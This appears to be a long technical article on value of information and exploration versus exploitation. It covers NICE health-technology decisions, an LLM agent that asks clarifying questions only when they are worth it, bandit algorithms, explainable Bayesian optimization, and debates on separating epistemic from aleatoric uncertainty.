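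Suppose A and B are treatments with the same cost, and B is tried once more and succeeds, giving it two successes in three tries. Its expected value rises to 0.60. The difference from A's 0.55 is far from significant, and the chance that B is better is only 61%. By Claxton's reasoning, the service should still adopt B if switching costs nothing. Perfect knowledge of B would still be worth 0.061 extra successes per patient, or about 613 among 10,000 future patients. This one result reverses the adoption decision but reduces the value of research only slightly, from 0.071 per patient.

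Public bodies have adopted at least part of this approach. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* describes how Claxton and colleagues at York turned it into methods for deciding when existing evidence justifies approval, whether more research would be worth its cost, and how to design that research. NICE, which issues guidance on treatments to Britain's National Health Service, has recommended value-of-information analysis in its methods guide since 2008. In the United States, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute has used the principles of this analysis to help set priorities for $2.6 billion of research funding.

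The University of York prepared its document for a national assessment of its research's influence, so it had every reason to rate that influence highly. Using "principles" to inform priorities is also weaker than ranking projects by a calculated value. Still, institutions have long used these methods to make decisions that are expensive and open to challenge.

### When approval stops the research

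Claxton's separation works well if a health service can adopt a treatment and study it at the same time, but often it cannot. In a report written to advise NICE, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) explain that approving a treatment can prevent further evidence from being gathered. Once NICE has approved a drug, its manufacturer has little incentive to pay for more trials. Doctors are also unlikely to think it ethical to randomly assign patients to go without a treatment that the health service now funds.

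Suppose that approving B, with an expected success rate of 0.60, would end all research on it. The alternative is to keep 1,000 patients on A while a study finds B's true rate. This delay loses an expected 50 successes (1,000 × 0.05). The better-informed choice then adds an average of 0.061 successes per later patient, so the delay is worthwhile if more than about 820 patients follow. (This leaves out the cost of the study and treats its result as perfect.) With 9,000 later patients, the service should delay approving B, even though nobody doubts that B has the higher expected value.

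Costs that the service cannot recover are another reason to wait. Equipment bought for a treatment may be useless if later research shows that the treatment does not work. A treatment can also harm patients early and benefit them only years later, so if the service reverses its decision before then, patients bear the harm without the benefit.

NICE therefore needs more choices than approval and rejection. An "only in research" recommendation restricts a treatment to patients who take part in a suitable study. "Approval with research" makes the treatment available more widely while the study goes on. Claxton and colleagues relate these to the circumstances roughly as follows, assuming that the research is worth its cost:

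| Circumstances | Recommendation that may be appropriate |
|---|---|
| Not expected to be cost-effective | Only in research |
| Expected to be cost-effective, and research can continue after approval | Approval with research |
| Expected to be cost-effective, but approval would prevent the research | Only in research |
| Expected to be cost-effective, research can continue, but there are large irrecoverable costs | Only in research, or even rejection |

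Their checklist starts with expected cost-effectiveness. The committee then considers whether there are irrecoverable costs, whether more research seems worthwhile and whether approval would leave room for it. It also considers whether some of the uncertainty will go away by itself, for instance when a price changes or another trial's results come out. The last two steps are to weigh the benefits of research and of approval against their costs. These steps need the most analysis, and the committee can often stop before reaching them.

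A manufacturer can make outright approval more attractive by lowering its price, but the price has to fall further than it would need to if only expected cost-effectiveness counted. Even a price of zero may not justify approval if there is enough doubt about whether the treatment works or does harm.

A recommendation to adopt now and learn later is worth much less if the research may never be done. At the time of the report, NICE had no credible way to make manufacturers carry out the studies promised under "approval with research", since it seemed unethical to withdraw a treatment from patients only because a study had not happened.

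Approving a drug can cut off evidence about that drug, but with everyday AI advice the danger is usually that the user gets no evidence about the option they don't choose. If an advisor recommends A every week because it has the higher expected value, and the user always follows that advice, the advisor will still have only two results for B a year later.

### An AI agent that weighs its questions

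AI agents can also learn by asking their users. A request to book a flight to London leaves out the budget, the preferred time and much else, but a long list of questions may annoy the user more than a slightly wrong booking. In January 2026, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, published a method that lets a language model ask a question only when the answer is worth more than the bother of giving it. It works as follows:

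1. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want, or to the conditions a patient might have. It then finds the action with the highest expected utility.
2. It considers a few questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no. For each question it estimates how likely each answer is.
3. For each possible answer, it estimates the probabilities again as if the user had already replied, and finds the best action under them.
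4. The value of a question is the average expected utility after the answer minus the expected utility of acting now. This is the expected value of sample information. The method subtracts a fixed cost for the user's effort.
5. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and repeats the process with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025, in four domains:

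| Domain | What the agent had to find | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | One animal out of 100 | 1 |
| Medical diagnosis | One condition out of 15, using real doctor–patient chats | 10 |
| Flights | Which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices | Score based on the user's hidden preferences |
| Online shopping | The right product, from a request with details removed | 0 to 1 |

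The value-of-information agent was compared with four simpler policies: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it is unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold. A confidence threshold doesn't account for what is at stake. In one example, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, at 55% confidence, and correctly guessed an alpaca. In a diagnosis, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much, it kept asking past 90% confidence, where a 90% threshold would have stopped with the wrong condition.

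The paper presents these as illustrations, and the overall scores are better evidence. The next table shows GPT-4.1's scores after deductions for the questions it asked. The table combines the scores for twenty questions and diagnosis, with ten animal games for each diagnosis, so a perfect score before deductions would be 20.

| Domain and cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best simpler policy |
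|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis, 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 (20 questions per animal, 10 per diagnosis) |
| Animals and diagnosis, 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 (10 questions) |
| Flights, 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 (3 or 4 questions) |
| Flights, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 (2 questions) |
| Shopping, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 (90% confidence) |
| Shopping, 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 (no questions) |

The margins are mostly small, and the method loses in two of the six rows. But the best simpler policy changes with almost every row, and a developer would have to find it by trial and error for every task and cost, while the value-of-information agent needed no such tuning. On flights at the lower cost, it earned the same reward as a policy of asking four questions, but asked 1.5 on average. Dong and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

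The method has two weaknesses. It evaluates only one question at a time, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Similarly, in the earlier calculations, a single trial of B is worth nothing under the pessimistic prior, even though full knowledge is worth something. The researchers also chose the cost of a question themselves and did not measure how much the questions bothered anyone.

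A more serious problem shows up when questions become expensive. In a separate set of runs on animals and diagnosis, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers varied the cost:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best simpler policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

An agent with accurate probabilities that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so it should not end up in the last row's position. The model most likely overestimated how much the answers would help, and so asked questions that were not worth their cost of 0.20 each. Consistent with this, Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnoses, where the rewards were highest, than for animals.

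## What does an exploration bonus add to an option's score?

For option B and ten decisions, an exact plan for when to explore has to cover only 55 possible records of successes and failures. With ten untested options and a hundred decisions, there are more than 10²² records, too many to list. Most algorithms take a shortcut by giving each option a score and picking the highest. Some of these scores have a clear meaning, such as a price or an expected gain. Others mean little outside the algorithm, and an advisor that presents them as ratings will mislead users.

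Mathematicians call the underlying problem the multi-armed bandit, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payoffs. The gambler learns about a machine only by playing it. On each turn, the gambler can play the machine that looks best so far (exploitation) or try another to learn about it (exploration). An advisor that recommends A or B every week has the same problem.

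### UCB1: a ceiling on the success rate

Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer introduced UCB1 in 2002. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound". The rule tries every option once and from then on picks the option with the highest value of

average result so far + √(2 ln n / m),

where m is the number of tries of that option and n is the number of tries of all options together. The second term is the exploration bonus. After the 1,002 tries in the running example, the scores are:

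- A: 0.55 + √(2 × 6.91 / 1,000) = 0.67
- B: 0.50 + √(2 × 6.91 / 2) = 3.13

UCB1 therefore picks B by a wide margin, although B can't succeed more than 100% of the time.

The score makes sense as a ceiling on an option's true success rate, not as a forecast of it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average of m results between 0 and 1 falls short of the true rate by ε or more is at most exp(−2mε²). Substituting the bonus for ε gives n⁻⁴, which is about one in a trillion after 1,002 tries in total. So A's true rate is almost certainly below 0.67, and B's is almost certainly below 3.13. B's ceiling adds no information, because success rates can't exceed 1 and the formula doesn't take that into account.

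UCB1's scores work well for ranking which option to try next. An option's bonus shrinks each time it is tried and rises slowly while others are tried, so UCB1 never permanently abandons an option. Over a long run, the expected number of tries of inferior options grows only with the logarithm of the total number of tries.

The price of that guarantee can be high in the short run. If B went on succeeding exactly half the time, UCB1 would try it about 500 times before returning to A, at a cost of about 25 successes. The exact plan for ten decisions gives up on B after a single failure. UCB1 can't make that adjustment because the number of decisions still to come is not one of its inputs. (In practice developers often shrink the bonus by hand.)

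### Thompson sampling: a random draw

William Thompson proposed a different approach in 1933, now called Thompson sampling. The algorithm keeps a posterior for each option's success rate, draws one rate at random from each posterior, and picks the option with the highest draw. A's rate is treated as known, so its draw is always 0.55. B's draw comes from Beta(2, 2) and might be 0.71 one time and 0.33 the next. The algorithm picks B whenever B's draw exceeds 0.55, which happens 42.5% of the time. This is also the probability that B is the better option.

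B's draws average 0.50, the same as its expected value, so this method adds no bonus on average. It explores because the draws vary, and it explores less as the posterior narrows. If B had 50 successes in 100 tries, it would pick B only about 16% of the time.

A single draw provides almost no information about an option. Two users who ask the same question can get opposite recommendations from the same evidence, and neither can tell from the answer that chance decided it. The share of draws that each option wins is informative, but the algorithm can run without calculating it.

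People seem to explore in two ways. The psychology review in *Uncertainty quantification and exploration-exploitation trade-off in humans* (Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti, 2021) describes "directed" exploration, which works like adding an uncertainty bonus to an option's estimated reward, and "random" exploration, which other researchers have linked to Thompson sampling.

### The Gittins index: a price

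Under some conditions, an exact solution scores each option separately. John Gittins found it in the 1970s, and the score is called the Gittins index. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

Suppose the user can either take an alternative with a known success rate g from now on, or try B and keep the right to switch to the alternative later. B's Gittins index is the value of g at which these two choices are equally good. Trying B is better only when g is below the index.

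The calculation needs B's posterior and a discount factor γ, the weight of the next result relative to the present one. The factor can also be read as the chance that another choice will follow this one, which makes the average number of choices 1/(1 − γ).

| Chance of another choice (γ) | Average number of choices | Gittins index of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.63 |
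| 0.95 | 20 | 0.68 |

A's index is 0.55 in every row because its rate is known. The user should start with A when there are two choices ahead on average, and with B when there are ten. Unlike 3.13, the 0.63 can be read as a success rate. A user with ten choices ahead, on average, should try B first unless the alternative is known to succeed more than 63% of the time. The gap of 0.13 between B's index and its expected value is an exploration bonus measured in successes.

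Scully and Terenin prove that always picking the highest index is optimal, but only under strict assumptions. Only the option that the user tries may change, and trying it must reveal nothing about the others. The discount has to be constant, and the user's probabilities have to be the right ones to average over. If B were a drug and a third option were a close chemical relative, a trial of one would be evidence about the other, and the guarantee would no longer hold. They call the theorem "rather fragile" for such reasons, though they also collect problems in which the index performs well without the guarantee. The index can also be hard to compute, especially when an option can be in a continuous range of states.

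### The knowledge gradient: one step of looking ahead

The knowledge gradient measures how much one more try of an option would improve the next decision. It uses the posteriors of all the options to calculate the expected rise in the highest expected value. For B this is 0.025, the value of one free trial, and for A it is zero.

When every try is also a real decision, the rule multiplies that gain by the number of later decisions and adds the option's expected value. With ten decisions to make, B scores 0.50 + 9 × 0.025 = 0.725 and A scores 0.55. The user can expect to gain the difference, 0.175, over all ten decisions by trying B once and then settling on whichever option looks better.

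With three decisions, the scores tie at 0.55. The full calculation favours B because it includes a second switch between options, which the rule leaves out. Under the pessimistic prior, where a single trial has no value, the rule never selects B, however many decisions remain.

Looking one step ahead can also rank options in the wrong order. In an example from Scully and Terenin, a person holds a prize of 10 and can open either or both of two boxes, at a cost of 1 each, before keeping the best prize found.

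| | Possible prizes | Expected gain from opening only this box | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 14 or 0, equally likely | 1.0 | 12 |
| Box 2 | 18 with probability 1/5, otherwise 0 | 0.6 | 13 |

Looking one step ahead favours box 1. Opening box 1 first, and box 2 only if box 1 is empty, gives 11.3 on average. The opposite order, which the Gittins index recommends, gives 11.4. The loss is small here but can be arbitrarily large in other versions of the problem.

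### What the top recommendation hides

The four rules give very different advice to someone who will choose only once, for whom A is plainly the better option:

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Advice for a single choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 0.67 | 3.13 | B |
| Thompson sampling | 0.55 | A random draw that averages 0.50 | B, 42.5% of the time |
| Gittins index (ten choices on average) | 0.55 | 0.63 | A, after recalculation with γ = 0 |
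| Knowledge gradient (ten choices) | 0.55 | 0.725 | A, after recalculation for one choice |

UCB1 picks B here to learn more about it, even though B is less likely to work. Anyone who acts on the recommendation gives up 0.05 in expected value in exchange for that information. If an advisor running on UCB1 shows only its top-scoring option, the user sees "Recommended: B" and will probably take this to mean that B is more likely to work.

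Printing the score as well doesn't solve the problem, because with a bonus of one standard deviation, B gets the same 0.72 as an option known to succeed 72% of the time. A user choosing once should much prefer the known option, but a user choosing many times might well want to start with B, because it could turn out to be better.

When a rule adds a bonus to an average, a developer can avoid this loss of information by reporting the two numbers separately, since the program computes both before adding them. With the Gittins index, subtracting the expected value from the index recovers the bonus. Thompson sampling has no bonus to report, but repeating the draw a few thousand times would show how often each option is chosen.

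When they analyse people's choices, Candelieri and colleagues treat expected improvement and uncertainty as two objectives instead of combining them into a single score. They call a choice rational if no alternative is better on one objective and at least as good on the other. A similar test works for expected value and uncertainty. A has the higher expected value and B is more uncertain, so either could be reasonable, depending on how much the user has to gain from learning. An option with 500 successes in 1,000 tries has a lower expected value than A and offers almost nothing to learn, so the test rules it out. The test therefore distinguishes B from the well-tested mediocre option without assigning a weight to uncertainty.

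### Bayesian optimization

Some problems have far too many options to try each of them even once. A battery researcher who mixes four ingredients can vary the proportions continuously, and every mixture takes a laboratory experiment to test. Bayesian optimization handles such cases by letting each result inform the predictions for similar settings. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any setting x, tried or untried, the model gives a predicted result μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near settings already tested and large far from them.
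2. Combine μ and σ into a score for each setting, using a formula that specialists call an acquisition function.
3. Test the setting with the best score.
4. Add the result to the data and start again.

Three common formulas show how much the choice of score matters. Let y⁺ be the best result so far, and let z = (μ − y⁺)/σ. Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. Suppose y⁺ is 10, setting P has a predicted result μ of 10 with a standard deviation σ of 1, and setting Q has μ = 9 and σ = 4.

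| Score | Formula | P | Q | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | Φ(z) | 0.50 | 0.40 | Chance of beating the best result so far |
| Expected improvement | (μ − y⁺)Φ(z) + σφ(z) | 0.40 | 1.15 | Average gain over the best result so far |
| Upper confidence bound | μ + 2σ | 12 | 17 | An optimistic guess |

The first score ranks P higher and the other two rank Q higher, using the same model and data. Expected improvement, like the knowledge gradient, evaluates options one step ahead, and its value is in the same units as the results. The upper confidence bound resembles UCB1, and the developer chooses the multiplier, which is 2 here.

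A user who receives only the proposal "test Q next" can't tell that the model predicts a worse result for Q than for P. If there are a dozen adjustable parameters, the user will also struggle to see which of them made the proposal attractive.

### ShapleyBO

*Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) presents ShapleyBO, a method for breaking a proposal's score into parts. It applies to scores that are sums, in particular the confidence bound. The goal in the paper is to find the lowest result, so the score is μ − λσ, where λ sets the weight on exploration, and lower scores are better.

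Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Here the members are the parameters. Parameter j's share, written φ_j, is the average change in the score when the method fixes that parameter at its proposed value, taken over all the orders in which it could fix the parameters one by one. The shares add up to the difference between the proposal's score and the average score. And because the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, each share splits into two parts:

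φ_j(μ − λσ) = φ_j(μ) − λφ_j(σ).

A parameter contributes to an option's score through the predicted result, which is exploitation, and through the model's epistemic uncertainty, which is exploration. A further version adds a separate term for noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, so that a cautious user can avoid settings with erratic results.

Rodemann and colleagues checked this version on an artificial problem with two parameters. They built it so that the second parameter mattered more for the underlying result and the first mattered far more for the noise. These are the contributions in the first round:

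| | Predicted result | Lack of knowledge | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter 1 | −100.2 | 2.4 | −13.9 | −111.8 |
| Parameter 2 | −163.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | −159.4 |

Negative numbers favour the proposal. The optimizer chose this setting almost entirely for its predicted result and, to a lesser extent, to avoid noise, while exploration counted slightly against it. This split matches how the problem was constructed. In another test that weighted exploration heavily, the exploration parts dominated early and the exploitation parts dominated later, as they should when a model has less left to learn.

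### Were the human partners real?

The paper's main experiment concerns a soft exosuit, a wearable device that supports the back during lifting. Two parameters control how much it helps with lifting and with lowering. In an earlier study, 15 healthy people lifted a 2 kg load under pairs of settings and said which they preferred. Rodemann and colleagues used these preferences to estimate how much each person would like any setting.

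The preferences came from real people, but a second Bayesian optimizer played the human partner who worked with the main optimizer. It started with 90 data points, to represent a person's prior knowledge, while the main optimizer started with three. The simulated partner could replace a proposal with its own. In the ShapleyBO team, it did so when the ratio between the two parameters' exploitation parts differed from the partner's usual ratio by more than a factor of two.

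The researchers compared the ShapleyBO team with the optimizer alone, the simulated human alone, and two other teams, one in which the partner stepped in at regular intervals and one in which the partner judged proposals by the raw parameter values. Over 40 simulated runs of ten rounds each, the ShapleyBO team did best on average for all 15 people, and its advantage was statistically significant for ten of them.

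This is decent evidence that the exploitation parts contain useful information for a partner who already knows a lot. When the researchers drastically cut the simulated human's starting knowledge, the optimizer alone beat every team. The results can't show whether separating exploitation from exploration helped, because no team in the comparison used Shapley values of the total score. The simulated human was also a program that applied a fixed rule to a ratio, so it couldn't misread an explanation or lose patience with it, as a real person might.

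### Tests on people

A conference version of the work, *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration For Exosuit Personalization* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2025), calls the experiment a simulation study and leaves a user study to future work. CISPA, the German research centre where Rodemann works, also says user studies are the next step.

In a separate project, Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023) had already shown real users a similar split. Their paper, *Looping in the Human*, describes CoExBO, a system for designing battery electrolytes. In each round the researcher chooses between two candidate mixtures, one from a standard upper confidence bound and one that also reflects the researcher's earlier choices. The system shows Shapley values for each candidate's score, predicted result and standard deviation. In the paper's illustration,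 a user picks a candidate because it explores a more uncertain region, which is reasoning that a bare recommendation would not allow.

Four battery researchers tried the system on two design problems, one involving a familiar mixture and one involving a mixture none of them knew. With the explanations, they picked the better candidate more often and the search converged faster. But the explanations came with maps of the model's predictions and, after each test, an estimate of the probability that the user had chosen correctly. Any of these could account for the gain, and four participants is a very small sample. Adachi and colleagues also report that one participant relied heavily on the optimizer's suggestions at first, while another kept trusting their own preferences even as the model improved.

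Larger studies have tested other kinds of explanation. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, asked 213 people online to adjust a simulated machine until it produced a soft-boiled egg. Participants succeeded in 29% of tasks when they saw only the optimizer's suggested settings, and in 54% when they also saw an explanation. A bar chart, a list of rules and a sentence of text worked about equally well.

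The difference is large, but everyone did the tasks without explanations first, so some of it may come from practice. The explanations also specified which parameters to adjust and within what range, which brought people closer to the answer whether or not they understood the optimizer any better. *Comparative Explanations* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) reports faster progress among five expert users who saw how two candidates differed in inputs and outcomes. Neither study showed participants whether the optimizer had proposed a setting because it expected a good result or because it had little data there.

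## Can an AI system measure what it does not know?

An exploration bonus is only as reliable as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty it is based on. For option B, that estimate comes from a prior and two results. A neural network that predicts whether a drug will help a particular patient has no such results to count, because its data probably don't include that patient. Machine-learning researchers try to separate the epistemic uncertainty in each prediction from the aleatoric uncertainty, but they disagree about how well this works.

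### The standard split

Let Y be an option's next result, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let θ be its success rate. The variance of Y then has two parts:

Var(Y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

The first part is aleatoric and the second epistemic. For B they are the familiar 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.25.

Researchers who work on classification mostly use entropy instead, a version that Yarin Gal's work of 2016 and 2017 made popular. The entropy of a result with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. It splits in the same way:

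H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ).

The last term, the mutual information, is how much the entropy of the next result would fall on average if θ were known.

| | Total | Outcome randomness | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, variance | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0 |
| B, variance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A, entropy in bits | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| B, entropy in bits | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

Lack of knowledge makes up 20% of B's total uncertainty by one measure and 16% by the other, so an advisor that reports this share should say which measure it used.

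An ordinary network produces one probability per case, and nobody can split a single 0.50 into its parts. Developers therefore generate several predictions and compare them. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and each draw from that distribution gives a slightly different prediction. The exact calculation is too expensive for large networks, so developers approximate it, for instance by switching off random parts of the network on each of 50 runs. A deep ensemble is simpler: the developer trains the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights. Here are two imaginary ensembles of five networks:

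| Predicted success rates | Total variance | Average of p(1 − p) | Variance between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.045 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first looks much like B and the second like a fair coin.

### Two estimates that move together

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collect evidence that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to tell apart in practice. They cite 2024 experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues on a wide range of methods, including deep ensembles, in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Sorting cases by one estimate therefore gives nearly the same order as sorting them by the other. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which epistemic estimates are supposed to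 do, and the epistemic estimates were as good as the aleatoric ones at predicting where human labellers disagree.

A high correlation doesn't prove the two concepts are the same, since a blurred photograph of a rare animal is both noisy and unfamiliar. But with estimates this highly correlated, a system that sends "epistemic" cases to data collection and "aleatoric" cases to a human would be sorting by little more than one number. The usual tests may not reveal this problem. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best strategies for spotting unfamiliar inputs and for choosing new training data differ from the scores commonly used for epistemic uncertainty.

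Some of the entanglement is unavoidable because B's 0.20 of outcome randomness is an average over possible success rates. If B's true rate is 0.5, the randomness is 0.25, and if the true rate is 0.9, it is 0.09. Uncertainty about the rate therefore makes B's randomness uncertain too, and further trials will change both estimates. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that no exact split is possible.

Researchers define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways. Suppose an option either always succeeds or always fails, and the two hypotheses are equally likely. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which is 1 bit here, the maximum, because the hypotheses predict opposite outcomes. Others count the remaining hypotheses and would call the uncertainty nearly minimal because there are only two. A third group measures distance from the training data, so its answer depends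 on what else the model has seen. The first definition is the most useful to an advisor here, because a single trial would show which hypothesis is true.

The meaning of "aleatoric" is no more stable. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they add. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because more data can't remove it, while others don't because a better model can. Noise in the data may also be reducible. *JUCAL* (2026), which describes a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce the aleatoric part. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

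### Ensembles that agree without knowing

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this objection with a counterexample, which can be restated using a drug. In adults, the drug works half the time, at random. In children, it works either always or never, with equal probability, and the adult results provide no evidence about which. An advisor must predict the result for a child.

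A million trials in adults would leave the advisor exactly as uncertain as before, while one trial in a child would remove the uncertainty completely. This uncertainty is entirely epistemic when measured by mutual information, the usual measure, but not epistemic at all under the usual definition, which covers only uncertainty that disappears with more training data. Young concludes that the measure and the definition can't both be right, and divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

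The example is extreme, but milder versions probably occur whenever an advisor applies trial results to people unlike those in the trial. Even if a trial includes a few children, the sample needed to learn about them grows in inverse proportion to their share. If one patient in a thousand is a child, the trial needs on the order of a thousand patients before researchers can learn much about children from it.

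Young also proves that an ensemble's disagreement can fail to match its epistemic uncertainty in two ways. If five networks learn perfectly to predict the next result from an option's record, each will give B a probability of 0.50. Their disagreement will be zero, although the variance of the belief about B's rate is still 0.05. In an experiment of this type, the ensemble's disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed flat. In the opposite case, the networks have so much spare capacity that the training data do not determine their predictions outside that data. Their disagreement there reflects their random initial weights, and a training setting controls its size.

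So a developer can change an ensemble's apparent epistemic uncertainty without changing what anyone knows about the options. An advisor that uses disagreement among the ensemble's members to set an exploration bonus would explore too little in the first case and by an arbitrary amount in the second.

### Starting from the decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. People use "epistemic uncertainty" for three quantities that can differ greatly: uncertainty about a model's internal parameters, mutual information, and the amount by which a prediction's uncertainty would actually fall after unlimited new data.

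B's mutual information, 0.16 bits, is a forecast of how far unlimited trials would reduce the entropy of the next result, averaged over what the advisor currently believes about B's true rate. The entropy is now 1 bit. It will stay there if the true rate is 0.5, and fall by 0.53 bits, to 0.47, if the true rate is 0.9. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested such forecasts after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, using very simple models for which they could calculate everything exactly. The forecasts could be badly wrong when there were few observations, which is when an advisor most needs them.

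Mutual information can still be a good guide to which data to collect next. In experiments where it predicted the long-run fall in uncertainty less accurately than total entropy did, choosing training data by mutual information still led to better models. The researchers' explanation is that mutual information tracks how much information the next observation will provide about the model's parameters, and data collectors usually plan only a short way ahead.

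The proposed replacement starts with a decision and a loss, which is a number for how bad each action is in each state of the world. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action. If the action is to estimate a quantity and the loss is the squared error, this uncertainty equals the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, it equals the entropy. Variance and entropy, the two standard measures, therefore suit these two tasks rather than a choice between A and B.

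For that choice, let the loss be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The best action on current evidence is A, with an expected loss of 0.45. With unlimited trials of B beforehand, the expected loss would be 0.379, so 0.071 of the uncertainty is reducible and the rest is not. A single trial would remove 0.025. These reductions equal the value-of-information figures given earlier. Bickford Smith and colleagues confirm that, with exact Bayesian updating, their estimate of the reduction equals Raiffa and Schlaifer's expected value of sample information.

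Bad forecasts are still a problem for this approach. To estimate the reduction, the model has to simulate data it has not seen, and its mistakes carry over into those simulations. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that a model's uncertainty alone can't show whether to trust it, and they call for checks against outside evidence.

### Defending and rebuilding the split

Some researchers think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can be saved. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) describes a defence by Sale and colleagues (2026), in which the distinction is meaningful relative to a stated set-up that specifies whether more data, additional features or a richer model are allowed. On this view, the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one set-up and epistemic in another without contradiction, and the faults critics have found are in particular formulas. This seems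 right, but it also means that "epistemic" tells a user little until someone describes the set-up.

Alamri and colleagues agree that the terms are meaningful once that is clear, and rebuild them from a chosen loss. For a success-or-failure prediction with squared loss, they obtain three terms:

(p̄ − p)² + Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)].

Here p is the true success rate and p̄ is the model's average prediction. The last two terms are the familiar split. The first, called grounding, measures how far the average prediction is from the true rate. If B's true rate were 0.7, the terms would be 0.04, 0.05 and 0.20. The advisor can calculate the last two from its own beliefs, but calculating the first requires knowing the true rate.

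The same framework explains why variance and entropy measures differ. If a belief spread evenly over success rates from 0.45 to 0.85 shifts to the range from 0.3 to 0.7, its variance stays the same, but its mutual information falls by about a tenth because entropy is more sensitive to differences near 0 and 1.

The paper's main proposal is to ask which resource would reduce the uncertainty: data, computing power or a more flexible model. The paper tests this on an artificial classification problem with known true probabilities and a curved boundary between the two classes, repeating each run 100 times.

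- With few data, a flexible neural network was overconfident. More data made it more uncertain while bringing its predictions closer to the truth.
- A model that could draw only a straight boundary remained more uncertain than the truth warranted, however much data it received.
- With 20,000 examples, very small networks were also too uncertain. Larger networks removed this excess, which would have passed for random noise under the standard split.
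- With only 200 examples, the largest networks were the most confident, but a network of intermediate size came closest to the truth.

An artificial problem with two input variables refutes the idea that more data always makes a model's predictions less uncertain, though it can't show how often these effects occur in deployed systems. B is another counterexample. Under the pessimistic prior, it has an expected value of 0.25 and a total variance of 0.19. If its true rate is 0.5, further trials will eventually raise that variance to 0.25.

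In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) try to repair the estimates themselves. Their system, CREDENCE, assesses texts using concepts that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among five prediction heads, and aleatoric uncertainty from a separate output trained to predict how much human annotators disagree. The table compares a small version of CREDENCE with a deep ensemble. A useful epistemic estimate should correlate with errors, and a useful aleatoric estimate should correlate with annotator disagreement.

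| Texts | Epistemic estimate and errors: ensemble | CREDENCE | Aleatoric estimate and disagreement: ensemble | CREDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Emotion | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Toxicity | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

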